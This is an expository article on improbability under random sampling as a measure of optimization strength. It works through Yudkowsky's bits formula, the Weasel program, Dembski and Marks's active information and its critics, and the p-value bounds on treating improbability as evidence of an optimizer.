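# Improbability under random sampling as a measure of optimization strength

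## The measure and the question

Improbability under random sampling is a proposed measure of optimization strength. It is based on the chance that a random draw from the same range of possibilities would have turned out at least as well as the result achieved. The smaller that chance, the stronger the optimization. An *optimizer*, in this usage, is any process that moves outcomes up a ranking from worse to better. It need not have a mind, so natural selection counts, as do engineers and chess programs.

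Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence and rationality, set out the measure in two blog posts in 2008. He published *Optimization* on 13 September and, according to a 2012 notice for its rerun, *Measuring Optimization Power* on 27 October. He expected readers to ask what he meant by "intelligence", and he wanted an answer that covered mindless processes as well as minds. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, also from 2008, he picked out a related, older definition by the computer scientists Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum, who defined intelligence as the power to quickly find an adequate solution in what looks beforehand like an immense search space. He thought this was about as close as anyone could get to his own notion without measuring optimization in bits.

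Whether such a number is usable, and for what, is a harder matter than the arithmetic, which is short.

### The formula

The calculation starts from an *outcome space*, the set of all outcomes or designs under comparison. In *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, which describes the idea without a formula, Yudkowsky takes this space to be possible futures when the optimizer is planning and possible designs when it is inventing.

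A *preference ordering* then ranks the outcomes from worse to better, with ties allowed. It does not specify how much better one outcome is than another. The ordering can be explicit, as when a buyer lists what she wants from a car, or implicit, as in natural selection, which favours more efficient replicators. It must not be circular. Yudkowsky mentions a case from evolutionary biology in which gene variant A displaces B, B displaces C, and C displaces A. He concludes that nobody can interpret a system going round such a loop as optimizing.

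The last ingredient is a *reference distribution*, which gives the probability of each outcome under "random sampling", or without the optimizer. When the outcome space is small and finite, the simplest choice is to give every outcome the same probability, so the calculation only requires counting outcomes. Much of the criticism of the measure starts from the fact that someone has to choose the reference distribution.

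With these in hand, the *improbability score* of an outcome x is:

score(x) = −log₂ P(a random draw ranks at least as high as x)

Yudkowsky calls this quantity optimization power and measures it in bits. The outcomes that rank at least as high as x form the *target*. The score is the base-2 logarithm of 1/p, where p is the total probability of the outcomes in the target. If p is 1/1000, for example, the score is log₂(1000), or about 10 bits. Each additional bit corresponds to halving the target's probability.

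Suppose there are eight equally likely outcomes with no ties. The second best has two outcomes in its target, itself and the best. A random draw lands on one of them with probability 2/8, or 1/4, so the score is 2 bits. The full list looks like this:

| Outcome | Size of target | Chance of doing at least as well | Score in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1 | 1/8 | 3.00 |
| Second | 2 | 2/8 | 2.00 |
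| Third | 3 | 3/8 | 1.42 |
| Fourth | 4 | 4/8 | 1.00 |
| Fifth | 5 | 5/8 | 0.68 |
| Sixth | 6 | 6/8 | 0.42 |
| Seventh | 7 | 7/8 | 0.19 |
| Worst | 8 | 8/8 | 0.00 |

If a random draw would match or beat an outcome only once in a million tries, that outcome scores −log₂(0.000001), or 19.9 bits, which Yudkowsky rounds to 20.

No outcome scores below zero, however bad it is. The maximum score depends on the outcome space, and with eight equally likely outcomes and no ties it is 3 bits. A random draw usually scores above zero. The eight scores in the table average about 1.1 bits, so a score of one or two bits is unremarkable. High scores are much rarer by chance, since the probability that a random draw scores b bits or more is at most 2^−b for any outcome space and ordering.

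The outcomes need not be equally likely. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a post that reviews several ways to quantify optimization, replaces the counting with a default distribution, which describes what someone expects to happen if the optimizer does nothing or takes some default action. Two bits then means that an outcome at least this good had a default probability of 1/4. If the default process lands on the best or second-best of the eight outcomes half the time, the second-best scores 1 bit instead of the 2 it scored before.

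In a comment under that post, Alex Altair, who works on the theory of optimization, distinguishes measuring optimization from defining it. He says optimization happens when the state of a system moves up an ordering, and the score measures the amount. He compares the score to length: every object has a length, but nobody would define "object" as "a thing that has length". An objection to the score therefore need not be an objection to the concept of an optimizer.

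### The Toyota Corolla

Yudkowsky's main example in *Optimization* is a Toyota Corolla, a family car made of roughly 10²⁹ atoms. Only a minute fraction of the ways to arrange that many atoms would make a car of any kind. He imagines trying one random arrangement per Planck interval (about 5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds). He says many ages of the universe would pass before one of them made a wheeled wagon, let alone an internal combustion engine.

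His remark implies a lower limit on the car's score, though he gives no figure. The universe is about 13.8 billion years old, or roughly 8 × 10⁶⁰ Planck intervals. If that many random draws would probably fail to produce a wagon, a wagon scores more than 200 bits. A Corolla scores more than the wagon because it ranks higher for anyone who wants to travel.

The example also works in a smaller space. Yudkowsky next considers only running vehicles made from the same atoms. Most of these would serve a human user less well than the Corolla does. Shuffling the parts of the Corolla's air conditioner, for instance, has thousands of possible results, and nearly all of them are still recognizably cars but rank lower in the ordering because their air conditioning doesn't work.

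The Corolla is *optimized*, because its designers had to hit an extremely small target just to get a working car. It is not *optimal*, since some arrangements of its atoms would be faster, safer and more economical vehicles. Yudkowsky adds that he does not mean "optimized" as praise. The Hillman Minx, an older British family car, is optimized too, and even a wooden wagon will not come from sawing boards into random shapes and nailing them together by coin flips.

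An outcome can be highly optimized without being optimal. It is optimal if nothing ranks above it, but in Yudkowsky's sense it is optimized to the degree that its target is improbable, and that target may contain many better outcomes. Suppose, for illustration, that there are a billion better designs for every design exactly as good as the Corolla, and that all designs are equally likely. Including the better designs makes the target about a billion times larger and lowers the score by about 30 bits, which is a modest deduction for an object that scores well over 200 bits.

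### Why the target includes everything better, and why the scale is logarithmic

The measure counts all the better outcomes as well as the one that occurred, because almost any exact outcome is improbable. Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* gives the example of flipping a fair coin 30 times. Every possible string of flips has a probability of 1 in 2³⁰, or about one in a billion. If the measure used the probability of the exact string, every string would score 30 bits, including those that nobody wanted. The same problem would arise with the Corolla, since any particular jumble of its atoms, specified down to the last one, is as improbable as one particular working car.

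Counting the whole target removes this problem, provided the outcomes can be ranked. Suppose more heads is better, and compare three strings of 30 flips, each equally improbable as an exact sequence. A string with 30 heads still scores 30 bits, because no other string does as well. A string with 20 heads scores 4.3 bits, because about 5 per cent of random strings have at least that many. A string with 15 heads scores 0.8 bits, because a random draw would do at least as well more than half the time.

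The measure counts all outcomes at least as good as the observed one, because counting only ties could give good and bad outcomes the same probability. In the table of eight, the best and worst outcomes each tie with no other, so each has an exact probability of 1/8. The probability of doing at least as well is 1/8 for the best outcome and 1 for the worst.

The rule depends on where the ordering comes from. Someone who waits for the coins to land and then ranks that exact string first can award it 30 bits every time. The ordering therefore needs some justification independent of the outcome being graded.

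Yudkowsky says he uses a logarithm because the numbers are so large. He writes that most optimizers produce results far more improbable than one in a trillion. Shuffling the letters of a book at random, for example, would take many more than a trillion tries to produce a play as good as Shakespeare's. The logarithms of such numbers are small enough to write down and compare.

Logarithms also make scores add. Suppose an object has two parts whose qualities are independent under the reference distribution. The chance that a random draw reaches a set level in each part is the product of the two separate chances, and the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. If each part is drawn from eight equally likely options, the second best in both scores 2 + 2 = 4 bits. Of the 64 combinations, 4 have both parts at that level or higher, which gives a chance of 1/16, or 4 bits.

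Both conditions are needed. Suppose a very good first part can make up for a weaker second part, so that only the sum of the two ranks matters. Then 6 of the 64 combinations do at least as well, and the score falls to 3.4 bits. If independence fails because the second part always copies the first, the second reaches the level whenever the first does, and the pair scores only 2 bits. Real machines have many parts that compensate for each other or vary together, so adding component scores will often give the wrong total for the whole.

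### What "usable" could mean

Yudkowsky concedes in *Measuring Optimization Power* that the exact score cannot be computed for the vast majority of real problems, such as designing a car. In *Optimization*, he says the same of every domain outside "the small and formal". He compares the score to two other ideals: Bayesian updating over all hypotheses, which means revising the probability of every possible explanation as evidence arrives, and the perfect maximization of expected utility. Nobody does either exactly, but both describe what practical methods are meant to approximate.

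This defence is reasonable but incomplete. An ideal measure can guide work even if no one can calculate it, and sometimes a rough bound is enough, as with the 200 bits for a wagon. But it has to be an ideal measure of something specific, and the score could serve at least three purposes.

One use of the measure is as evidence that an optimizer was at work. Yudkowsky describes the score as how surprised an observer would be by an outcome if she believed no optimizer was present. A very surprising outcome gives her reason to doubt that belief.

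The score could also record how far an outcome was pushed up the ordering. Yudkowsky suggests calling it the negentropy, or negative entropy, of a system relative to a preference ordering, a term borrowed from physics, where entropy is roughly a measure of disorder. In his example, a single switch decides whether the world is saved or destroyed, and nobody knows how it is set. An operation that forces the switch into the right position removes one bit of disorder from something people care about. Thermodynamics requires the operation to release at least as much disorder somewhere else, for example as a photon of waste heat that nobody cares about.

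Finally, one might want to measure the optimizer's ability, to predict how well it would do on another task or to compare it with another optimizer. Yudkowsky did not equate the raw score with intelligence. *Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*, which he posted the next day, divides the score by the resources used.

A number can serve one of these purposes well and another badly. If the switch's two positions are equally likely beforehand, setting it correctly scores 1 bit. This is a complete record of the result, because the outcome is the best available and the score cannot go higher. The score is almost worthless as evidence, because the switch would have been in the right position half the time with nobody near it. It is no better as a measure of ability, because a child and a team of engineers would both score 1 bit.

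A reader's comment under *Measuring Optimization Power* raises a different problem. A machine solves a puzzle with eight possible states and always leaves it in the single best one, which scores 3 bits. If it does the same with a second, separate puzzle, the total is 6 bits, because scores for independent parts add, and after a hundred puzzles the total is 300. A score of 300 bits is much stronger evidence than 3 that something is steering the puzzles, and it is a fair record of how much has changed, but the machine is no better at puzzles than it was on the first run. The commenter suggests keeping the original score for the pressure exerted on a given occasion and defining the optimizer's power as the average score to expect from a run when the optimizer is present. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* likewise defines the optimization power of an action as the expected score of its possible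 outcomes. An action that yields the best of eight outcomes half the time and the worst the other half would have a power of 1.5 bits, although each run scores either 3 or 0.

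## How an optimizer makes improbable designs probable

### Two probabilities for one design

Shaking a box of atoms will practically never produce a rabbit, yet rabbits are common. Both facts hold because they concern different probabilities. The first, q, is the chance that a random draw does at least as well as a given design, and the improbability score is log₂(1/q). The second, p, is the chance that the process which made the design does at least as well. An optimizer makes p much larger than q without changing q.

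Yudkowsky writes in *Optimization* that when he describes his measure to popular audiences, someone usually asks whether it is the creationists' argument that a working rabbit would be astonishingly unlikely to arise by chance. He agrees that it would be, but replies that the argument fails because it leaves out natural selection, which retains chance mutations for non-chance reasons. Over a few billion years, the retained changes add up to a rabbit.

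Nobody can calculate p for a rabbit, but the target includes every arrangement of the atoms that survives and reproduces at least as well as a rabbit does. Natural selection has filled the Earth with well-adapted organisms, so it evidently reaches such targets far more often than shaking the atoms at random would. The probability that it produces a rabbit in particular may still be small, since a different animal might have evolved if history had gone slightly differently.

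Keeping p and q apart also answers most of an objection in the comments on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*. One commenter argued that if optimization means hitting a surprisingly small target, then learning how an optimizer works should make its results less optimized, because they stop being surprising. By that reasoning, a programmer who wrote an optimization algorithm and knew where it would end up would not have written an optimizer at all. Altair replied that the score is computed as if no optimizer were present, whatever the observer believes. The surprise disappears in a different calculation, which takes the optimizer into account.

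A random shuffle puts all 52 cards of a deck in order with probability 1/52!, so a deck sorted by a program scores about 226 bits. The programmer knows that her program always works, so p is 1 and the result doesn't surprise her. The score is still 226 bits, because her knowledge doesn't change the probability that a random shuffle would sort the deck. The commenter replied that to someone who knew everything, nothing would ever be an optimizer. This follows only if that person includes their knowledge of the program in the reference distribution, which is supposed to describe what happens without the program. Another commenter's complaint still holds, because q, unlike an object's length, depends on somebody's choice of probabilities.

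### Best-of-n sampling

The simplest way to raise p is to draw more than once. *Best-of-n sampling* draws n candidates at random and keeps the one that ranks highest. It requires a way to compare candidates but no knowledge of how to make a good one.

If the ranking is continuous, so that ties have probability zero, the expected score has an exact formula:

expected score = H_n / ln 2 bits, where H_n = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n

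The derivation starts with a single random draw, which scores more than one bit if it lands in the top half of the ranking, more than two bits if it lands in the top quarter, and more than b bits with probability 2^−b. All n draws score b or less with probability (1 − 2^−b)^n, so the best of them scores more than b with probability 1 − (1 − 2^−b)^n. The expected score of the best draw is the integral of this probability over all b from zero up. Substituting v = 1 − 2^−b turns it into 1/ln 2 times the integral of (1 − v^n)/(1 − v) from 0 to 1. The fraction equals 1 + v + v² + … + v^(n−1), and integrating term by term gives an expected score of (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n)/ln 2 bits.

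| Number of draws | Expected score of the best, in bits |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.44 |
| 2 | 2.16 |
| 10 | 4.23 |
| 100 | 7.48 |
| 1,000 | 10.80 |
| 1,000,000 | 20.76 |

A single draw averages 1.44 bits here, compared with about 1.1 bits in the earlier list of eight outcomes. The earlier average is lower because each outcome in a short list makes up a sizeable part of its own target. For a large number of draws n, the expected score is close to log₂ n + 0.83, so doubling the draws adds about one bit.

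Adding computing power extends an exhaustive search only slightly. William Dembski, a leading advocate of intelligent design, and Robert Marks, an electrical engineer, illustrate this in *Conservation of Information in Search* (2009). If a machine can search exhaustively for a target of B bits in an hour, a machine twice as fast can manage only B + 1 bits in the same time. Running 1,024 machines in parallel adds 10 bits. The wooden wagon, at more than 200 bits, would take more than 10⁶⁰ draws, so whatever produces wagons must do something other than draw designs at random and compare them.

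### Cumulative selection and the Weasel program

*Cumulative selection* is repeated variation and selection in which each round starts from what the last one kept. The evolutionary biologist Richard Dawkins illustrated it in *The Blind Watchmaker* with a computer program now known as Weasel. Its target is a line from *Hamlet*, METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL, which has 28 characters including the spaces. With 26 letters and a space, 27²⁸ strings of that length are possible, or about 1.2 × 10⁴⁰. Only one is the target, so the phrase scores 133 bits.

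The program copies a random string many times with occasional errors. It keeps the copy that matches the target in the most places and repeats the process with that copy until the match is complete. This takes hundreds or thousands of tries, depending on settings such as the error rate and the number of copies per round. The evolutionary biologist Joe Felsenstein gives a figure of about 728 tries for one version, in *A peer-reviewed article that supports ID . . . or something else*. Best-of-n sampling with 728 tries and the same ranking would most likely produce a string with five of the 28 characters right.

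Partial credit greatly reduces the number of tries needed. If only the complete phrase counts, all 28 characters have to be right in the same try. Their chances multiply, so the average number of tries is 27²⁸. Now suppose that each correct character counts by itself and then stays in place. Finding one character takes 27 tries on average, whatever the state of the others. Even if the program looks for them one after another, the tries add up to only 28 × 27 = 756 on average. The phrase is still as improbable under random sampling as before, but each try now needs only one correct character, which has a 1 in 27 chance.

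Dembski and Marks analyse a faster variant, partitioned search, in which each try fills all the open places at once and correct characters lock in. Dawkins's own program is usually taken to breed whole strings without locking any characters, though one commenter under *Dembski and Marks Get One Past the Reviewers* (2009) considered the difference very minor. The chance that partitioned search has found the whole phrase after Q tries is (1 − (26/27)^Q)^28, or 52 per cent after 100 tries and 98.5 per cent after 200. A hundred random tries at the whole phrase would succeed with probability about 8 × 10⁻³⁹.

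The same thing happens with a string of L binary digits. Dembski and Marks consider a program that flips one randomly chosen digit at a time and keeps the change only if it improves the match with the target. If every digit is wrong at the start, the program needs L × H_L flips on average, where H_L = 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/L, the same sum as in the best-of-n formula. The last corrections take the most flips, because by then most flips hit digits that are already correct. For 131 digits, nearly as many bits as in the Weasel phrase, the average is about 715 flips.

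None of this works without partial credit. Suppose a version of partitioned search gave credit only for complete words and started with the spaces already in place. All eight letters of METHINKS would then have to appear by chance in the same try, which would take 27⁸ tries on average, or about 280 billion. The other words are shorter and would appear much sooner.

| What earns credit | Average number of tries |
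|---|---|
| Only the whole phrase | 1.2 × 10⁴⁰ |
| Each complete word | 2.8 × 10¹¹ |
| Each correct character | about 105 |

The largest step that gets no partial credit therefore determines how long the whole search takes. A combination lock is the extreme case. As Dembski and Marks point out, two failed combinations give no information about what to try third, so selection has nothing to keep. Partial credit can also lead the search to a mediocre design that every small change makes worse, when the only better designs are very different from it.

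Unlike natural selection, Weasel has a target sentence fixed in advance. Another commenter under *Dembski and Marks Get One Past the Reviewers* objects to analysing evolution as a search algorithm of any kind, because variation and selection operate only in the present. But the arithmetic of partial credit needs no distant goal, only small improvements that are useful when they occur, so that a population keeps them.

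### Active information

Dembski and Marks measure how much a process improves on random sampling by its *active information*, log₂(p/q). They use the letters the other way round, with p for the random draw. Their scheme divides the difficulty of a target into two parts:

log₂(1/q) = log₂(p/q) + log₂(1/p)

The left side, which they call endogenous information, is the difficulty of hitting the target by a random draw, and also the improbability score of an outcome that barely falls within the target. The last term, exogenous information, is the difficulty that remains when the process is used. If the process always succeeds, p is 1, no difficulty remains, and the active information equals the full improbability score. Tellgren, in *Comments on Dembski-Marks's "active information"*, observes that all three quantities are probabilities that Dembski and Marks have log-transformed and renamed "information".

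Their introductory example is a lock with five wheels, each numbered from zero to nine. Someone with eight tries opens it with probability 8/100,000, which corresponds to 13.6 bits. If she knows that every digit is even, only 3,125 combinations remain and her chance rises to 8/3,125, or 8.6 bits. Her knowledge provides 5 bits of active information. If someone tells her that all the digits are odd when they are even, her chance falls to zero, which is worse than guessing at random.

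Knowing the general character of a target can also help. According to Dembski and Marks, knowing English letter frequencies is worth about 0.7 bits per character, or about 20 bits for a phrase as long as the one in Weasel. The same frequencies would ruin a search for a passage from *Gadsby*, a novel written without the letter E.

The Weasel program's active information depends on how many random draws it is compared with. Suppose the program is practically certain to reach the phrase within 728 tries, so that p is about 1. Compared with one random draw, its active information is the full 133 bits. Compared with 728 random draws, which are 728 times more likely to succeed than one, it is 9.5 bits less, or about 124. Felsenstein gets 124 bits by taking the logarithm of the ratio between the roughly 10⁴⁰ tries a monkey at a typewriter would need and the program's 728.

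The missing 9.5 bits are central to a dispute over what active information means. Dembski and Marks describe it as information about the specific problem, but they also count repeated random draws as a source of it, with two draws supplying 1 bit and 1,024 draws supplying 10 bits. In a counterexample from the blog post *Work is not information* (2009), a researcher looking for a DNA sequence of 300 bases rolls a four-sided die 300 times and tests the result. Repeating this procedure a thousand times raises her chance of success, but she has done more work without using any more knowledge.

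This objection is correct, and comparing equal numbers of tries answers it. Dembski and Marks (2010) allow for this comparison in *The Search for a Search* by treating Q draws as one query in a larger space, where a blind query already has Q times the chance of success. In this comparison, best-of-n sampling has no active information, but Weasel keeps its 124 bits, which come from using the result of one try to choose the next.

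### The search for a search

In Weasel, those 124 bits come from the programmer, who typed in the target phrase and instructed the program to compare every string with it. Dembski argues that something similar holds for successful searches in general, including natural selection. *Conservation of Information Made Simple* (Evolution News & Views, 2012) uses the example of an Easter egg hunt. A child who hears "warmer" and "colder" finds the egg much sooner than one who searches blindly, but whoever gives the hints must know where the egg is. The article claims that such guidance is as hard to find as the egg itself.

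Suppose that all possible searches for one fixed target have an average chance of success q, the same as a random draw. Then the share of them that succeed with probability p or better is at most q/p, because a larger share would by itself push the average above (q/p) × p, which is q. This is an instance of Markov's inequality. A search picked at random is therefore this good with probability at most q/p, which makes it an event of at least log₂(p/q) bits. The active information of a search that succeeds with probability p is exactly log₂(p/q) bits, so getting such an optimizer by random choice is improbable by at least as many bits as the optimizer contributes.

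The grid that Dembski and Marks use for their examples, which has 16 squares and one target, illustrates the premise. A random draw hits the target with probability 1/16. A search that picks at random from the four squares of the right-hand column succeeds with probability 1/4 if the target is in that column and 0 otherwise. Averaged over all 16 possible target positions, its chance of success is also 1/16. Every other search has the same average, because its probabilities of picking each square must add up to 1. The average is also 1/16 if the target stays fixed and the average is taken over all searches, as long as it favours no square over another.

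At most a quarter of all searches can then find a given square with probability 1/4 or better. The true share depends on how one averages over the searches. Dembski and Marks represent each search by the probabilities it gives to the squares and treat all such sets as equally likely. For a grid of N squares, the share of searches that find a given square with probability at least p is then (1 − p)^(N−1), which here is 1.3 per cent. Finding a search with 2 bits of active information therefore takes more than 6 bits of information. They prove that, for small targets, the information needed to find the search grows exponentially with the active information required.

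The inequality is not in doubt, but its relevance to natural selection depends on whether real optimizers resemble random picks from the searches being averaged. Felsenstein and Tom English, a computer scientist who had used the term "conservation of information" in a 1996 paper, take this up in *Fitness surfaces and searches*, a response to a later version of the theorem by Dembski, Winston Ewert and Marks. They point out that its average includes processes that ignore fitness and others that seek out unfit organisms. Ewert confirmed how broad the collection is in a comment quoted in *Dembski's, Ewert's and Marks's Concept of a Search Applied to Exhaustive Searches* (2013). He describes a search as having six components and says that picking a search at random means picking each component at random. One component chooses the final result from the candidates examined, so a random search may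 find the target and return something else.

To show how unusual even crude selection is among these processes, Felsenstein and English imagine an organism with a DNA sequence of 1,000 bases. There are 4¹⁰⁰⁰ such sequences, and the target is the fittest, which scores 2,000 bits. The organism starts at a random sequence. In each generation it examines the 3,000 sequences that differ from its own by one base and moves to the fittest of them, unless its own is fitter. After one move it has reached the target if it started there or at any of the target's 3,000 neighbours. Its chance of success is therefore 3,001 times that of a random draw, or 11.6 bits of active information.

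This holds for any assignment of fitness to sequences. After the first move, the search depends on how smooth the fitness surface is, meaning how similar each sequence's fitness is to that of its neighbours. In the most favourable case, every move leads towards the target. About 1.2 × 10¹⁰⁷ starting points then reach it within 49 moves, and the active information is 356 bits. Since any two sequences differ by at most 1,000 changes, 1,000 moves would be enough from any starting point.

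At the other extreme is a "white noise" surface, where changing one base gives a fitness unrelated to the old one. English simulated this case and found that the organism typically got stuck at a sequence fitter than 99.98 per cent of all others. That is a score of 12.3 bits, about what best-of-n sampling would achieve with 3,000 draws. The results are similar because each neighbour on such a surface amounts to a fresh random draw, so selection cannot accumulate improvements.

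Real organisms do not live on white-noise surfaces. Felsenstein and English attribute this to ordinary physics, in which most things interact weakly with most other things. Felsenstein had earlier given the example that moving a pebble in his back yard disturbs a few blades of grass but does not rearrange the trees and fences. Similarly, changing one base usually leaves most of the organism working as before, so two harmful changes together tend to be worse than either alone, and two helpful changes together tend to be better.

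Dembski and Marks can reply that this smoothness is itself active information and needs a source. Felsenstein and English accept that Dembski and Marks would count it that way, and say that an argument about who set up the laws of physics belongs with cosmologists. The reply still does not support the conclusion about natural selection, because the share q/p measures only how rare good searches are among all the searches that can be described mathematically. Working out how likely a physical world is to contain a good search would require a probability distribution over physical worlds, which nobody has. Even the share is undefined until someone chooses how to weight the searches. The blog that carried *Work is not information* also noted that one of Dembski and Marks's conference papers treats the set of all search algorithms as finite. The set is infinite once algorithms can make random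 choices, so the share cannot be calculated by counting algorithms.

In *Nature's Missing Law of Information*, Dembski introduces a 2025 monograph whose subtitle states that search processes only redistribute existing information. The monograph opens with the claim that anything evolutionary algorithms output must first be programmed into them. In the forum thread *Biocomplexity article by William Dembski scores 2*, a critic describes a defender of this claim who insisted that a program was merely repeating what its author had put in, yet could not find the program's solution himself. The case shows that Weasel can be a misleading example, because its programmer supplied the answer, whereas many programmers supply only a test for recognizing good answers. The test is outside information in the sense that it helps the search, but a person can write it without knowing what will pass.

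### Whether the maker counts once or every time

If making an optimizer is the improbable part, it matters how often the optimizer gets used. A car factory is hard to build, but the next car it makes will almost certainly run. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, took years to develop and could then play another game with little extra work. Yudkowsky points out in *Optimization* that Deep Blue's opponent can predict its victory much more easily than its moves. The probability p that Deep Blue wins is high, while q, the probability that random legal moves would win, is tiny.

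If the formula is taken literally, every car and every won game gets the full score. The scores add, as they did for the machine with a hundred puzzles, so a thousand Corollas score a thousand times as much as one. If the reference distribution includes the factory, the next Corolla scores almost nothing, because the factory would have produced another car at least as good anyway. An intermediate choice is a reference distribution in which factories are very rare but always produce identical cars. A thousand Corollas then score about as much as the first one, for the same reason that a part that always copies another adds nothing to the pair's score.

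A similar limit applies to chess games, even though they are not copies of one another. Suppose that beating a strong player scores 100 bits and that a chess program occupies one megabyte, or 8 million bits. Flipping a coin for each bit would produce this program with probability 2^−8,000,000, so its improbability is at most 8 million bits, however many games it wins. The sum of the scores for its separate games reaches 8 million bits after 80,000 wins and continues to rise.

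Scoring each item separately is a reasonable way to record how far the world has moved, but it doesn't measure how much optimization the designers did. They did most of it before the first car left the factory, and the later cars mainly confirm that the factory works. A measure of the designers' optimization should therefore count what went into creating the factory only once. Yudkowsky hints at this approach when he suggests that one way to measure intelligence is to ask how much prior cognitive optimization it would take to get the same result with equal or fewer resources.

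Counting the maker only once still requires deciding what belongs to the maker. A reader of *Optimization* said he might be able to build a motor vehicle with a workshop, a junkyard and the internet, but on a desert island he could probably build only a litter or perhaps a wooden bicycle. Yudkowsky replied that this is one reason he prefers to speak of optimization processes, since a nuclear power plant takes an economy and a history of science as well as a crew of engineers. The reader then asked whether anyone could say if a wagon in 1850 required more or better optimization than a car in 1950. The car required more if the count starts from raw atoms, but either could have required more if it starts from the tools and knowledge available in each year.

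## Improbability as evidence that an optimizer was at work

### From surprise to evidence

In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky claims that a highly optimized event is strong evidence that an optimizer produced it. He reasons that the score measures how surprising the outcome would be without an optimizer, and that an outcome that would be very surprising without one is strong evidence that one was present.

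The second step needs another premise. Yudkowsky appeals to Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, and Bayes' rule compares two hypotheses. Let O be the hypothesis that an optimizer was at work, N the hypothesis that none was, and E the observation. Then:

P(O | E) / P(N | E) = P(O) / P(N) × P(E | O) / P(E | N)

Let E be the fact that the outcome fell in the target, O the hypothesis that an optimizer exists, and N the hypothesis that there is none and the outcome was sampled at random. The odds on an optimizer after observing E are the prior odds multiplied by the *likelihood ratio*, P(E | O) / P(E | N). A score of s bits means that P(E | N) is 2^−s, but it doesn't determine P(E | O) or the prior odds.

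In logarithmic form, the evidence for an optimizer is s − log₂(1/P(E | O)) bits, where s is the outcome's score and P(E | O) is the probability that the supposed optimizer would do at least that well. This quantity is the supposed optimizer's active information. An outcome that scores 20 bits provides 20 bits of evidence for an optimizer that was certain to do at least that well, about 10 bits for one that would do so once in a thousand attempts, and none for one that does no better than a random draw. If the odds against an optimizer were a million to one, 20 bits of evidence would only raise them to roughly even.

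Yudkowsky's wording partly fills this gap, because he means optimizers that produce such outcomes, for which P(E | O) is high by definition. But an optimizer with this particular goal and enough ability to reach it has a lower prior probability than an optimizer of some kind, so the difficulty moves from the likelihood ratio to the prior odds.

### The p-value objection

A commenter under the 2008 post objected that the argument repeats the fallacy behind p-values. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. The commenter wanted to compare how probable the observed outcome is with and without an optimizer, ignoring better outcomes that did not happen. Suppose everyone knows in advance that any optimizer would reach at least 100 bits. An outcome of 10 bits is then evidence against an optimizer, even though a random draw would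 do at least that well only once in 1,024 tries.

If the null hypothesis is "no optimizer" and the test ranks results by the preference ordering, the p-value is exactly the probability of the target, and the improbability score is −log₂ p. Statisticians call this quantity the *S-value* and interpret it as a number of coin flips, so a result with an S-value of 10 bits is as surprising as ten heads in a row. The string with 20 heads out of 30, which scored 4.3 bits in the first section, has a p-value just under 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance.

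The commenter's example depends on the difference between "at least 10 bits" and "exactly 10 bits". Someone who learns only that the outcome scored at least 10 bits should favour an optimizer by 1,024 to 1, because an optimizer was certain to do that well. Learning that the score was exactly 10 would instead rule the optimizer out. *Rejection Odds and Rejection Ratios* (Bayarri, Benjamin and colleagues, 2015) makes a similar distinction between the odds a researcher can state before an experiment, which depend on the test's power, and the odds after seeing the actual data, which are the ones that apply to an observer who knows the exact score.

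The commenter added that the argument might work if an optimizer were equally likely to exert any number of bits. This is nearly right. Suppose the optimizer's score is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1,000 bits. On a continuous ranking, an outcome of s bits then provides s − 9.4 bits of evidence for an optimizer. The evidence is 9.4 bits less than the score because the hypothesis spreads its probability over a wide range of scores. A 10-bit outcome provides about half a bit of evidence, and a 100-bit outcome provides more than 90.

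### How much evidence a score can provide

Statisticians have worked out how far a p-value can overstate the evidence when nobody has specified the alternative hypothesis. In *Calibration of p Values for Testing Precise Null Hypotheses*, Sellke, Bayarri and Berger (2001) simulate a series of drug trials in which half the drugs have a negligible effect. Among drugs whose trial gives a p-value of 0.05, at least 23 per cent are ineffective, and typically close to half are. At 0.01, the share is at least 7 per cent and typically about 15 per cent.

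This happens because p-values just under 0.05 are not much more common for effective drugs than for ineffective ones. An ineffective drug gives a p-value between 0.04 and 0.05 exactly 1 per cent of the time. An effective drug does so at most 3.7 per cent of the time, whatever the size of its effect, because a strong drug usually gives a much smaller p-value. If the trial reported only that the p-value was below 0.05, the minimum share of ineffective drugs would drop from 23 per cent to 4.8 per cent. Sellke and colleagues call replacing the exact p-value with "below 0.05" an egregious mistake.

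They propose a simple correction. For a p-value below 1/e (about 0.37), the likelihood ratio against the null hypothesis is at most

1 / (−e × p × ln p)

For a 10-bit outcome, p is 1/1024 and the formula gives about 54, so the outcome provides at most 5.8 bits of evidence for an optimizer. In general, a score of s bits provides at most s − log₂ s − 0.9 bits of evidence.

| Score in bits | Most evidence the bound allows, in bits |
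|---|---|
| 4.3 (p = 0.05) | 1.3 |
| 10 | 5.8 |
| 20 | 14.8 |
| 100 | 92.4 |
| 200 | 191.4 |

The correction removes a smaller share of the evidence as the score rises, from more than two thirds at 4.3 bits to less than a twentieth at 200 bits, the lower limit for the wooden wagon. The corrected figures are still upper limits on the evidence. Sellke and colleagues warn that their correction remains biased against the null hypothesis because it assumes the alternative that best fits the data.

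The bound also requires that every p-value be equally likely under the null hypothesis, which takes a correct reference distribution and a ranking without large groups of ties. Without an optimizer, an outcome that has reached s bits has a 1/2 chance of reaching s + 1, whatever s is. The bound requires that this chance not fall as s rises when an optimizer is at work.

The simplest optimizers of this sort have exponentially distributed scores with some average m. The probability density of a score s is then (1/m) × e^(−s/m). For a given s, this is largest when m equals s, so the density at 10 bits is highest for an optimizer that averages 10 bits. That density is 1/(10e), and dividing it by the density for a random draw, ln 2 × 2^−10, gives the figure of 54, which is the highest ratio for any optimizer that meets the condition.

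Suppose an optimizer breaks the condition by always producing outcomes between 10 and 11 bits. A random draw lands in that range with probability 1/2048, so even a 10-bit outcome provides 11 bits of evidence for this optimizer over random sampling. The same outcome rules out an optimizer that always reaches 100 bits. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on which optimizers are plausible. Sellke and colleagues recommend their correction for checking a null hypothesis without an explicit alternative, and a full comparison when the alternative is known.

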